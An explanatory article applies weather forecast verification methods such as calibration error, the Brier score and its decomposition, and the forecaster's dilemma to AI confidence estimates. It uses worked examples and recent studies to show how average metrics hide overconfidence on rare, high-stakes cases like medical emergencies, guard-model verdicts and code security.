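# Checking AI confidence on rare, high-stakes cases with methods from extreme-weather forecast verification

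## Confidence, calibration and forecast verification

Forecast verification means comparing a record of forecasts with what happened, to judge how good the forecasts were. Meteorologists developed most of its methods, but the methods work for any system that assigns probabilities to uncertain events, as many AI systems now do. A language model may put its confidence in a diagnosis at 95%, and a filter that screens requests for danger may put the chance of harm at 0.1%. Both numbers are forecasts, and anyone who records them and later learns the outcomes can check them the way a weather service checks its stated chances of rain. Checking matters most, and is hardest to do well, in the few cases where a confident error does serious damage.

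### Where an AI system's confidence comes from

An AI system's confidence is the probability it gives, in words, in numbers or through its internal scores, that its answer is right or that an event will occur. The simplest way to get this probability is to ask the system. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares two kinds of self-report, a percentage like 73% and a hedge in ordinary language that the researchers convert into a probability, with two signals that need no self-report. The first uses token probabilities. Before the model writes A, B, C or D on a multiple-choice question, it assigns a score to each letter, and the researchers rescale the four scores to sum to one to get a probability for each option. The second is agreement, which the researchers measure by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives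 the same answer.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods of estimating a model's confidence in medical consultations. Ten used token probabilities, 13 used agreement between answers, and four asked the model to report its own confidence. Sixteen of the 27 need access to the model's internals, so an evaluator who can only send questions and read replies cannot use them.

Classifiers that watch for harm produce confidence in much the same way. A guard model is a language model that labels a user's request, or another model's reply, as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, computed its confidence from the raw scores $z$ of the two label tokens:

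$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

If "safe" outscores "unsafe" by 6.9, the probability of "unsafe" comes out at about 0.1%.

When a model reasons at length before answering, what its stated confidence measures also depends on when it is stated. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that confidence stated before the reasoning estimates how often the model would solve the problem over all the attempts it might make, while confidence stated afterwards estimates how likely one particular answer is to be right. A record that includes both therefore mixes two different forecasts.

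These signals may not all measure the same thing. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) elicited confidence from five small open models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The rank correlations between the formats were close to zero, at 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 stated 90 or higher, and in 26.8% of those cases the same model chose to pass. Under that scoring, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so passing contradicts a stated confidence of 90%. Any finding about a model's confidence therefore applies only to the signal measured and the prompt used to obtain it.

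### One forecast, two forms of overconfidence

If every request is either safe or harmful, 99.9% confidence that a request is safe is the same forecast as a 0.1% chance of harm. So a monitor's overconfidence can show up as stated confidence above the actual success rate, or as a stated probability of failure below the actual failure rate.

Suppose the monitor passes 10,000 requests, each with 99.9% confidence that it is safe. About 10 of them should then be harmful. If 100 are, then only 99% were safe. The monitor's confidence was 0.9 percentage points too high, and harm was ten times as common as expected. A safety team that hears only about the 0.9-point gap may well dismiss it as a rounding error.

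### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the things a calibrated system gives 90%, 90% happen. Write $p$ for the stated probability and $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Calibration then requires, for every value of $p$ that the system uses,

$$\Pr(y=1\mid p)=p$$

Only a collection of forecasts can pass or fail this test, because rain after a single forecast of a 10% chance doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

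Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plots how often the event occurred in each bin. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. *Forecast verification*, an online guide that meteorologists maintain, explains that points below the diagonal mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. The points for the monitor in the example fall below the diagonal if the plot shows the probability of safety and above it if the plot shows the probability of harm, so readers need to check the axis label before deciding which way a system errs.

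AI researchers usually reduce the diagram to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ cases fall in bin $m$, $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence, and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them that turned out right. For forecasts of an event, the event's frequency replaces accuracy.

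For example, a screening tool might rate 100 requests. It gives 80 of them a 10% chance of being harmful, and 4 of those are harmful (5%). It gives the other 20 a 70% chance, and 16 of those are harmful (80%). The gaps between the predicted and actual rates are 0.05 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. The nine guard models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 did worse. The best average ECE was 0.144 on users' requests and 0.114 on models' replies, and several of the guard models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

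A low ECE doesn't show that a tool can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Twenty of the 100 requests were harmful, so the base rate (the share of all cases in which the event occurs) is 20%. Suppose a tool assigns a 20% probability to every request without reading any of them. All its forecasts fall into one bin, where the stated probability and the observed frequency are both 20%. Its ECE is therefore zero, which is better than the real screening tool's, but its forecasts can't help anyone decide which request to block. Finlay and colleagues similarly warn that a language model that always states its average accuracy can look well calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong.

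### The Brier score

The standard remedy comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. In its modern form the Brier score is the average of these:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's, because he added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain". His 1950 article gives an example of ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale). Stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale).

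Brier's main worry was that forecasters "play the system", announcing whatever scores well instead of what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is $q$ but announces $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second is zero only when $p=q$, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by announcing the probability they believe. Some natural-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believed in a 30% chance of rain would expect a penalty of $0.3+0.4p$, and would minimize it by announcing 0%.

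A score that rewards honesty in this sense is called a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if, when a forecaster believes the distribution $G$, announcing any other distribution $F$ never has a lower expected penalty than announcing $G$ (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, *Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2015). It is strictly proper if every other $F$ has a higher expected penalty. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, but the log score penalizes misplaced certainty far more heavily.

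The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated value $p_k$, with $n_k$ forecasts in each group, and write $\bar y_k$ for the event's frequency in the group and $\bar y$ for the base rate:

$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

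Reliability measures calibration error, so lower values are better, despite its name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different event rates, and higher values are better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so forecasters can't change it.

For the screening tool, reliability is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.004. The event rates in its two groups, 5% and 80%, differ from the base rate by 0.15 and 0.60, so resolution is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

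| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening tool | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.074 |
| Always 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The Brier score correctly ranks the screening tool above the tool that always states 20%. Relative to the base-rate forecast, the screening tool has a skill score of 1 − 0.074/0.16, or about 0.54, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. Its miscalibration is also easy to correct. Relabelling the 10% forecasts as 5% and the 70% forecasts as 80% reduces the reliability term to zero. Relabelling cannot help the tool that always states 20%, because that tool gives every request the same forecast.

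Language models show the same reversal. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After calibration, verbal confidence had a lower ECE than agreement between sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068), but its resolution was half as large (0.032 against 0.064) and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). Always stating the base rate would have given a Brier score of 0.202. The verbal signal looked well calibrated largely because it stayed near the base rate. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the figures can't be used to judge the leading systems of 2026, but any model can get a low ECE by staying near the base rate. Brier had already warned that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not show how useful the forecasts are.

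### How weather services made it routine

The study of forecast verification goes back to the dispute over Sergeant John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, but routine checking of probabilities came much later. In June 1965, George Cressman of the US Weather Bureau wrote to the regional directors that probability was the most practical language for telling the public how uncertain a forecast was. *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) describes the trials that followed in the western states. For six months, forecasters at 6 centres and 26 local stations made daily rain probabilities, which the Bureau kept from the public, and received monthly Brier-type scores; other stations plotted their own reliability curves. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) dates the nationwide programme to 1965, while *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for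 Mentioning Precipitation* (1973) says it was implemented in spring 1966. National verification also began in 1966, at first with punched cards and by July 1975 with fully automatic data collection (Dallavalle and Dagostaro, 2004, *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*). *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities, and Bickel, Floehr and Kim later analysed 7 million rain forecasts from a single 12-month period. Similarly, people who evaluate AI must use a large set of stated probabilities, mostly about routine cases, to judge how far to trust the AI on the few cases that could end in disaster.

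### Three meanings of "rare case"

The phrase "rare case" is ambiguous, and it matters which meaning an evaluator intends. Suppose a health chatbot answers 10,000 questions.

It may mean a rare kind of input. Perhaps 100 of the questions describe a medical emergency. An evaluator can pick these out from the questions alone, before anyone knows whether the answers were good, using only information the chatbot also had.

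A rare case may instead mean one with a rare outcome, such as an answer that turns out to be dangerously wrong. Lerch and colleagues use "extreme events" in this sense, for observations in the tails of the distribution. We can identify these cases only after we know the outcomes, and selecting them this way makes even a perfectly calibrated system look wrong. Suppose such a system gives a 10% chance of disaster to a large set of cases, and one in ten ends in disaster. If we keep only the disasters, every remaining forecast looks far too low, although the system made no mistake. A list of disasters can't show whether a system is calibrated, because calibration depends on how often disaster follows a given forecast, and the list leaves out the cases where it didn't.

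Finally, it may mean a rarely stated, extreme probability, which an evaluator can identify as soon as the system issues it. What counts as extreme depends on the base rate. Where rain falls in 4% of periods, a 20% forecast is five times the norm and so a strong statement, according to instructions to forecasters included in Diemer, which compare it to forecasting 100% where the norm is 20%. With language models, modest confidence is often rarer than extreme confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked simply for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, so "99% sure" from such a model is extreme but not rare.

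The three groups can overlap without being the same. Perhaps 5 of the chatbot's 20 dangerous answers concern emergencies, and the chatbot may have assigned 99% confidence to all 20.

Rarity is also different from severity. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, follow Murphy in using a base rate below 5% to identify forecasts of "rare and severe events", but that threshold only measures how often an event happens. Severity depends on the loss it causes. Stephenson, Casati and Wilson (2004), in *Verification of Rare Extreme Events*, express the risk of loss as the probability of the hazard multiplied by vulnerability and exposure, so a windstorm that would be catastrophic over a city may do little harm over open sea. Similarly, a model's wrong drug dose loses a point in a quiz but may kill a patient if a hospital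 system passes it on unchecked, even though the model's output and stated confidence could be the same in both cases. An evaluator therefore can't determine severity from the model's answers or from how rarely an error occurs, and needs to know where the answers go and who acts on them.

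## How a good average hides overconfidence on rare cases

Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 health questions and states 95% confidence every time. Of these questions, 99,500 are routine and 500 describe an emergency, such as chest pain or a child who has swallowed bleach. The assistant correctly answers 94,700 of the routine questions and 300 of the emergency questions.

| | Questions | Right answers implied by 95% confidence | Actual right answers | Accuracy |
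|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99,500 | 94,525 | 94,700 | 95.2% |
| Emergency | 500 | 475 | 300 | 60% |
| All | 100,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 | 95% |

Every answer carries the same confidence, so all 100,000 fall into one bin. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 95%, so the ECE is zero and the reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. But in an emergency, the assistant puts the chance of a wrong answer at 5% when the actual rate is 40%, eight times as high.

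### Cancellation and dilution

One reason the ECE misses this is cancellation. The assistant gave 175 more right answers to routine questions than its confidence implied, and 175 fewer to emergencies. The ECE takes the absolute value of a gap only after averaging within the bin, so the surplus and the shortfall wipe each other out. In general, if a group makes up a share $\pi$ of the cases in a bin and the system is overconfident on that group by $g$, the bin looks perfect whenever the system is underconfident on the remaining cases by

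$$u=\frac{\pi g}{1-\pi}$$

With $\pi=0.005$ and $g=0.35$, $u$ is 0.00176, or about 0.18 percentage points. If the group were rarer and $g$ stayed the same, even less underconfidence on the other cases would hide the group's overconfidence.

Ordinary recalibration produces this exact cancellation. If developers adjust a system's confidence until it matches overall accuracy on a large test set, any overconfidence on a small group must be balanced by an equal amount of underconfidence elsewhere. If the assistant had originally stated 97% confidence, a successful recalibration would have lowered it to 95% and produced exactly the table above.

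Dilution hides the problem even when nothing cancels. Suppose the assistant had got exactly 95% of the routine questions right. The emergencies would then stand alone as an error, but they are only one case in 200, so they would raise the ECE by

$$0.005\times0.35=0.00175$$

An ECE of 0.00175 would give an evaluator little reason to investigate, since even the best average ECE in Liu and colleagues' tests of guard models was about 65 times as large. If the model got all 500 emergencies wrong, the ECE would rise only to 0.00475. In a test of 10,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the overall accuracy by about 0.002, which is more than the 0.00175 that the emergencies contribute to the ECE.

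### How little the Brier score changes

The Brier score squares each error before averaging, so a surplus in one group can't offset a shortfall in another. Dilution still affects it, though. The assistant's 95,000 right answers cost 0.05² each and its 5,000 wrong answers cost 0.95² each, which gives

$$\text{BS}=0.95\times0.0025+0.05\times0.9025=0.0475$$

If the assistant stated 60% confidence in emergencies and changed nothing else, its Brier score on those questions would fall by a third, from 0.3625 to 0.24. Over all 100,000 questions, the score would improve by 0.005 × 0.35², or about 0.0006, from 0.0475 to 0.0469.

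A developer could get the same improvement by teaching the assistant to answer 68 more of the 99,500 routine questions correctly. With 69 more, a version that still states 95% confidence in every emergency would have a lower Brier score than the version that correctly states 60%, so anyone choosing between the releases by Brier score would pick the more dangerous one.

The Brier score is still proper here, so the honest forecast of 60% gets a better expected score, but only slightly. Switching to the log score hardly helps, since the same correction moves it from 0.1985 to 0.1957. Threshold-weighted versions of the Brier score can give more weight to the probabilities at which decisions change, but the plain version counts a question about hay fever as much as a question about a stroke.

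### Why recalibrating the confidence score cannot repair it

Developers usually correct miscalibration after training by passing each confidence through a fixed function. The most common choice, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable number $T$:

$$p'=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit, and the developer picks the $T$ that best fits past outcomes. Values of $T$ above 1 pull every confidence towards 50%. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits a step function that never decreases from stated confidence to observed accuracy. But both methods use only the stated confidence as input, so any two answers stated at 95% get the same adjusted confidence.

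For the assistant, that number should be 95%, because 95% of all its answers are right. Temperature scaling would therefore give $T=1$ and change nothing. Setting $T$ to about 7.3 would lower the confidence on emergencies to the correct 60%, but it would also lower the confidence to 60% on 99,500 routine answers that are right 95.2% of the time. Neither more data nor a more complex function of the confidence would fix this.

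Real systems vary their confidence, which gives recalibration slightly more information to use. If the assistant stated 93% in every emergency and 95% otherwise, isotonic regression could map 93% to 60%. Temperature scaling could not, because the $T$ that turns 93% into 60% also turns 95% into 61%. If many routine questions also got 93%, isotonic regression would fail too.

Correcting this overconfidence requires information about the question. For example, a rule could lower confidence to 60% whenever the user describes an emergency. Multicalibration, a concept from computer science, generalizes this approach by requiring calibration within each group in a set chosen beforehand. Even with the emergency rule, all 500 emergencies would get 60% confidence, so the user still couldn't tell the 300 right answers from the 200 wrong ones.

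*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested how useful language models' confidence would be for deciding which questions to pass to a human. It used AfriMMLU, a set of 500 exam questions that translators put into 16 African languages. Each model answers the questions it is most confident about first and stops when its error rate would exceed its own error rate in English. On average, seven models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions under that rule (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). Grimbly then recalibrated each language separately with Platt scaling, which fits a rising curve to the confidence. The ECE in the African languages fell, but the share of answerable questions didn't change. It couldn't, because a rising curve changes the confidence in each answer without changing the order of the answers.

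The models' confidence ranked answers poorly in the African languages to begin with. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, confidence was higher for the right one 82% of the time in English and 60% in the African languages. Chance would give 50%. Language may not be the whole cause. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched the African level, the difference nearly vanished, because confidence ranked hard English answers badly as well. When he instead matched questions by their difficulty in English, most of the difference remained. But the models still got fewer of the African versions right, so this comparison can't separate a weaker confidence signal from the effect of harder questions.

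### Mapping miscalibration without preset groups

A developer can recalibrate emergencies or Swahili separately only after someone has thought of testing them separately. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, try to find the troubled groups without a list. They start from a set of questions, each with the model's confidence $f$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The difference $r=y-f$ is the residual. For an answer with 95% confidence, the residual is either +0.05 or −0.95, so a single residual is mostly noise. An average over many similar questions is more useful. If it is negative, the model is overconfident on questions of that kind, and if it is positive, the model is underconfident. What they want is a map of this average over all possible questions $x$:

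$$\delta(x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y-f(X)\mid X=x\,]$$

Deciding which questions count as similar is the hard part, because the model may be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another that shares its topic and most of its words. So the method learns a measure of similarity for this purpose.

The researchers first record the model's internal activity at the last word of the question, as a long list of numbers. A small neural network, $\phi$, turns that list into a point in a space of 128 dimensions. They then estimate the map at any question by averaging the residuals of known questions, giving nearby points more weight:

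$$\hat\delta(x)=\frac{\sum_i K_i\,r_i}{\sum_i K_i},\qquad K_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ (not the function in the temperature formula) sets how far a neighbourhood reaches.

Training maximizes the average of $\hat\delta^2$. If the network places overconfident and underconfident questions close together, their residuals cancel and $\hat\delta$ stays near zero, as in the assistant's single bin, so the network has to separate the two kinds to raise its score. Placing every question far from all the others would also raise the score, but each $\hat\delta$ would then be only that question's own residual. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty whenever the neighbours' total weight falls below 20. They choose $\sigma$ and the strength of the penalty by adding $\hat\delta$ to the model's confidence on held-out questions and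 checking which settings give the best Brier score. They then apply the map to test questions and mark the region where $\hat\delta$ is below −0.05 as overconfident and the region where it is above 0.05 as underconfident.

They first tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true miscalibration. They scattered 10,000 points over three clusters and made the simulated model overconfident in one, underconfident in another and accurate in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. The map of miscalibration that the method learned without cluster labels had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values.

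In the main study, the researchers report testing twelve language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of questions, although their appendix names only ten models. One set asks which of two chatbot replies people preferred, another contains medical exam questions, and the other two are general exams. The researchers used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, because their confidence is more spread out. For each of the 48 combinations of model and question set, they compared the smoothed ECE over all test questions with that in the worse of the two marked regions. The marked region had a higher error than the whole set in 80% of combinations, and the difference was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48.

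A search for bad regions will find some even in pure noise, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated their whole procedure on shuffled outcomes, 20 times for each of six combinations. For the smallest Llama model on the medical questions, the excess was 0.084 with the real outcomes and 0.000 with the shuffled ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the preferred replies, it was 0.135 and 0.063, respectively. The region is real in both cases, but the search would have found almost half of the apparent Qwen3 excess in noise.

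Much as the health example would suggest, two ordinary recalibration methods, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, improved calibration over all the questions together but had inconsistent effects on the marked regions. They also often worsened calibration on questions where it was already good. Correcting each confidence with the map reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions. In several model families, miscalibration varied more from question to question as the models got larger, so size alone is little reason to trust a model's confidence.

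None of this shows that the method can find rare groups. In the 18 combinations with the largest excess, the worst region held on average 41% of the test questions, whereas emergencies make up only one in 200. The training goal is also an average over all questions, so rare groups have little effect on it. Separating the assistant's 500 emergencies perfectly would add only 0.005 × 0.35², or about 0.0006. The network also learns from batches of 1,024 questions, each with about five emergencies. These are too few to supply a total weight of 20, so the penalty would push the network to mix them with routine questions. The researchers warn that the method may miss failures on underrepresented groups. It can show that a good overall ECE hides large regions of miscalibration, but anyone worried about emergencies still has to identify them and test them separately.

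### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Existing measurements of language models on subsets cover hard, unfamiliar or security-relevant cases, not catastrophes. The medical questions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used come from exams, where a wrong answer harms nobody. Direct evidence would require a large set of real or realistic emergencies, with the model's confidence and an expert verdict on each answer. None of the experiments described here includes such a set, and the models they tested are older than the leading systems of late 2026. The experiments can still show whether overconfidence is concentrated in particular kinds of case, as the example assumes.

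Overconfidence is concentrated in hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured the stated confidence and accuracy of eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. That 9-point gap hides large differences in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 71% confidence on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and got 45% right. On reading questions from a college entrance exam, it stated 83% and got 99% right. When the 86 puzzles and 173 reading questions are pooled, its average confidence is 79% and its accuracy is 81%. An evaluator who saw only the pooled averages would conclude that the model was slightly underconfident.

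Logic puzzles and reading passages differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test that varies little else. The model is given an American's sex and an age the person has reached. It must guess the age at death and state the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers don't need to wait for actual deaths or judge difficulty by the models' own mistakes. On the 1-year version, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. On the 20-year version, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%.

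Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Suppose accuracy runs from 10% on the hardest questions to 90% on the easiest, while confidence runs only from 30% to 70%. If hard and easy questions are equally common, average confidence and average accuracy are both 50%, but the system is 20 points overconfident on the hardest questions and 20 points underconfident on the easiest. Errors cancel like this whenever a system adjusts its confidence too little for difficulty and someone has tuned it to be right on average.

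Overconfidence rises with difficulty much more in some models than in others. The researchers fitted a line to overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the best possible guess's probability of being right. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models. Going from a question where the best guess succeeds 90% of the time to one where it succeeds 10% of the time would raise overconfidence by about 13 points for the reasoning models and 59 for the chat models. Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memorized data. An automated check found strong signs of specific life-table figures in about 70% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in almost none from the two Claude reasoning models. The effect persisted when the researchers kept only the replies without such signs.

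Chat models also gave 91% of their LifeEval confidences in multiples of 5%. A model that reports in steps of 5 points cannot report a 1% chance of disaster differently from a 0.1% chance, however good its underlying judgement.

This is relevant to emergencies only if they are harder for the model than the average question. Many probably are, since the right answer can depend on details that a patient leaves out, but some have textbook answers. An evaluator would have to measure the model's accuracy on emergencies before assuming that the hard-easy effect applies.

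### Unfamiliar questions

A model may know a subject less well than its fluency suggests. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 factual questions about local history, customs and expressions in 11 languages, written from native-language sources so that knowledge picked up in English would help less. Most of the models whose confidence was checked were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated confidence above 90%. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.341 for GPT-5.2 to 0.682 for Qwen3-Next. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than any other model and still had an ECE of 0.391.

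Chen and colleagues built their test in a way that makes models look more overconfident than they would in ordinary use. They ran candidate questions past three language models, five times each, and flagged those the models usually got right, which reviewers might then revise or replace. Removing questions that models can answer lowers accuracy without lowering confidence as much, so even a calibrated model would look overconfident on the remaining questions. The models used for screening were mostly not the ones tested, which reduces this effect, but different models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. The main analysis also includes no familiar questions for comparison. The results therefore show severe overconfidence on this set, but not how much of it comes from unfamiliarity.

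### Counting confident errors

Since the ECE averages over everything, some researchers count the dangerous cases directly. The confident-error rate is the share of all cases in which the system is wrong and its confidence $c_i$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{CER}_\tau=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,c_i\ge\tau\ \text{and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\,]$$

With a threshold of 90%, the health assistant's rate is 5% overall and 40% in emergencies. If the assistant lowered its confidence in emergencies to 60%, the emergency rate would drop to zero, but the overall rate only to 4.8%. So dilution affects this measure too, and an evaluator needs to compute it separately for the group of interest.

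Confident errors alone don't prove overconfidence, because a 95% forecast should be wrong one time in 20. The assistant makes 4,800 confident errors on routine questions, where its confidence is if anything slightly too low. But if answers count as confident at 80% or above, a calibrated system's confident-error rate, the share of its confident answers that are wrong, should not exceed 20% over a large test. A rate well above that shows overconfidence.

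*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) reports a rate close to this limit in an older model, GPT-4.1 mini. When the model had to answer all 532 yes-or-no factual questions, it was wrong with at least 80% confidence on 21.1% of them. When a cautious prompt let it decline, the rate fell to 2.8%, but the model answered only 43% of the questions. Declining accounts for only part of the improvement, since confident errors also fell as a share of the answers given, from 21% to under 7%. Okutomi wrote the questions himself, and each subject had only 35 to 64 of them, so the differences between subjects are uncertain.

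The rates are far higher for computer code. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked three models for their confidence that code they had just written was secure, then tested the code against attacks. One part of the study used 100 short Python tasks, each designed to invite a particular security flaw. The other used 125 tasks that required fixing a known flaw in a real software project with many files.

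| Model | ECE, short tasks | ECE, real projects | Confident errors, short tasks | Confident errors, real projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.411 | 0.697 | 16.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.161 | 0.721 | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.241 | 0.734 | 9.0% | 73.9% |

The threshold was again 80%, so the rates on real projects are three to four times the maximum for a calibrated system. On the short tasks, all three models stayed under that limit, so the confident-error rate alone would not have revealed their overconfidence. A company that tested a coding assistant on short tasks would get little warning of how the assistant behaves in the company's own software.

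The definition of "secure" inflates some of these figures. Siddiq and colleagues counted code as secure only if it also worked, so a patch that failed an ordinary test counted as a security error. On the short tasks, however, their prompt told the model to assume that the code worked before judging its security. A model could answer that question with perfect calibration and still look overconfident. The study also gives a reason not to assume that overconfidence is always worst where the stakes are highest, because on the short tasks all three models were less well calibrated about whether their code worked than about whether it was secure. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the ECE was about 0.77 for functionality and 0.25 for security.

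Guard models also make confident errors. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guard models on seven public test sets and plotted each model's ECE against its rate of errors made with more than 90% confidence. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, did well on both measures. It hides words in a text and checks whether they are easier to fill in if the text is assumed to be safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones but had a substantially higher rate of confident errors than LLaDA-Guard. When the researchers showed the guards requests a few words at a time, most went from a low estimated probability of harm to near certainty as soon as an alarming phrase appeared, regardless of the rest of the request.

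In the comparison, Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same average ECE, 0.127 and 0.126, but very different log scores, 1.69 and 0.50. The log score penalizes extremely confident errors most, so the gap suggests that Llama Guard 4 makes such errors and that its average ECE hides them. A guard would score about 1.7 if an eighth of its verdicts were wrong and it gave the correct label a one-in-a-million probability in each of those cases. An operator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would miss these errors.

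An average over test sets can mislead in the same way as an average over questions. Llama Guard 3 has the second-lowest average ECE of the 13 models, 0.095, but its ECE is 0.025 on one set of chatbot replies and 0.266 on another. Even within a single set, the confident-error rate that Lek and colleagues use counts false alarms and missed dangers equally. A guard that is 99% sure "how to kill a mosquito" is dangerous adds as much to the rate as one that is 99% sure a working recipe for nerve gas is harmless.

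## Valid and invalid ways to select the cases

An average over all cases can hide what happens in the dangerous ones, so evaluators should also assess those separately. They can select cases by the forecast, or by circumstances known before the outcome, if they take some precautions, but selecting the cases that ended badly invalidates the evaluation.

### The forecaster's dilemma

If people judge forecasts only when disaster has struck, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They introduce it with press coverage of economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and with the trial over the failure to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each. The country's Supreme Court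 acquitted the scientists in 2015.

They demonstrate it with a simulation. Each outcome $Y$ has a predictable part $\mu$ and some noise:

$$\mu\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac13\right),\qquad Y\mid\mu\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\mu,\tfrac23\right)$$

The outcomes therefore have mean 0 and variance 1, and a third of that variance is predictable. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and forecasts it. The unconditional forecaster always forecasts 0. The extremist also knows $\mu$ but adds 2.5 to it every time. Lerch and colleagues drew 10,000 outcomes and computed each forecaster's mean absolute error on all the outcomes and then on the top 5%, those above 1.64.

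| Forecaster | Error, all outcomes | Error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

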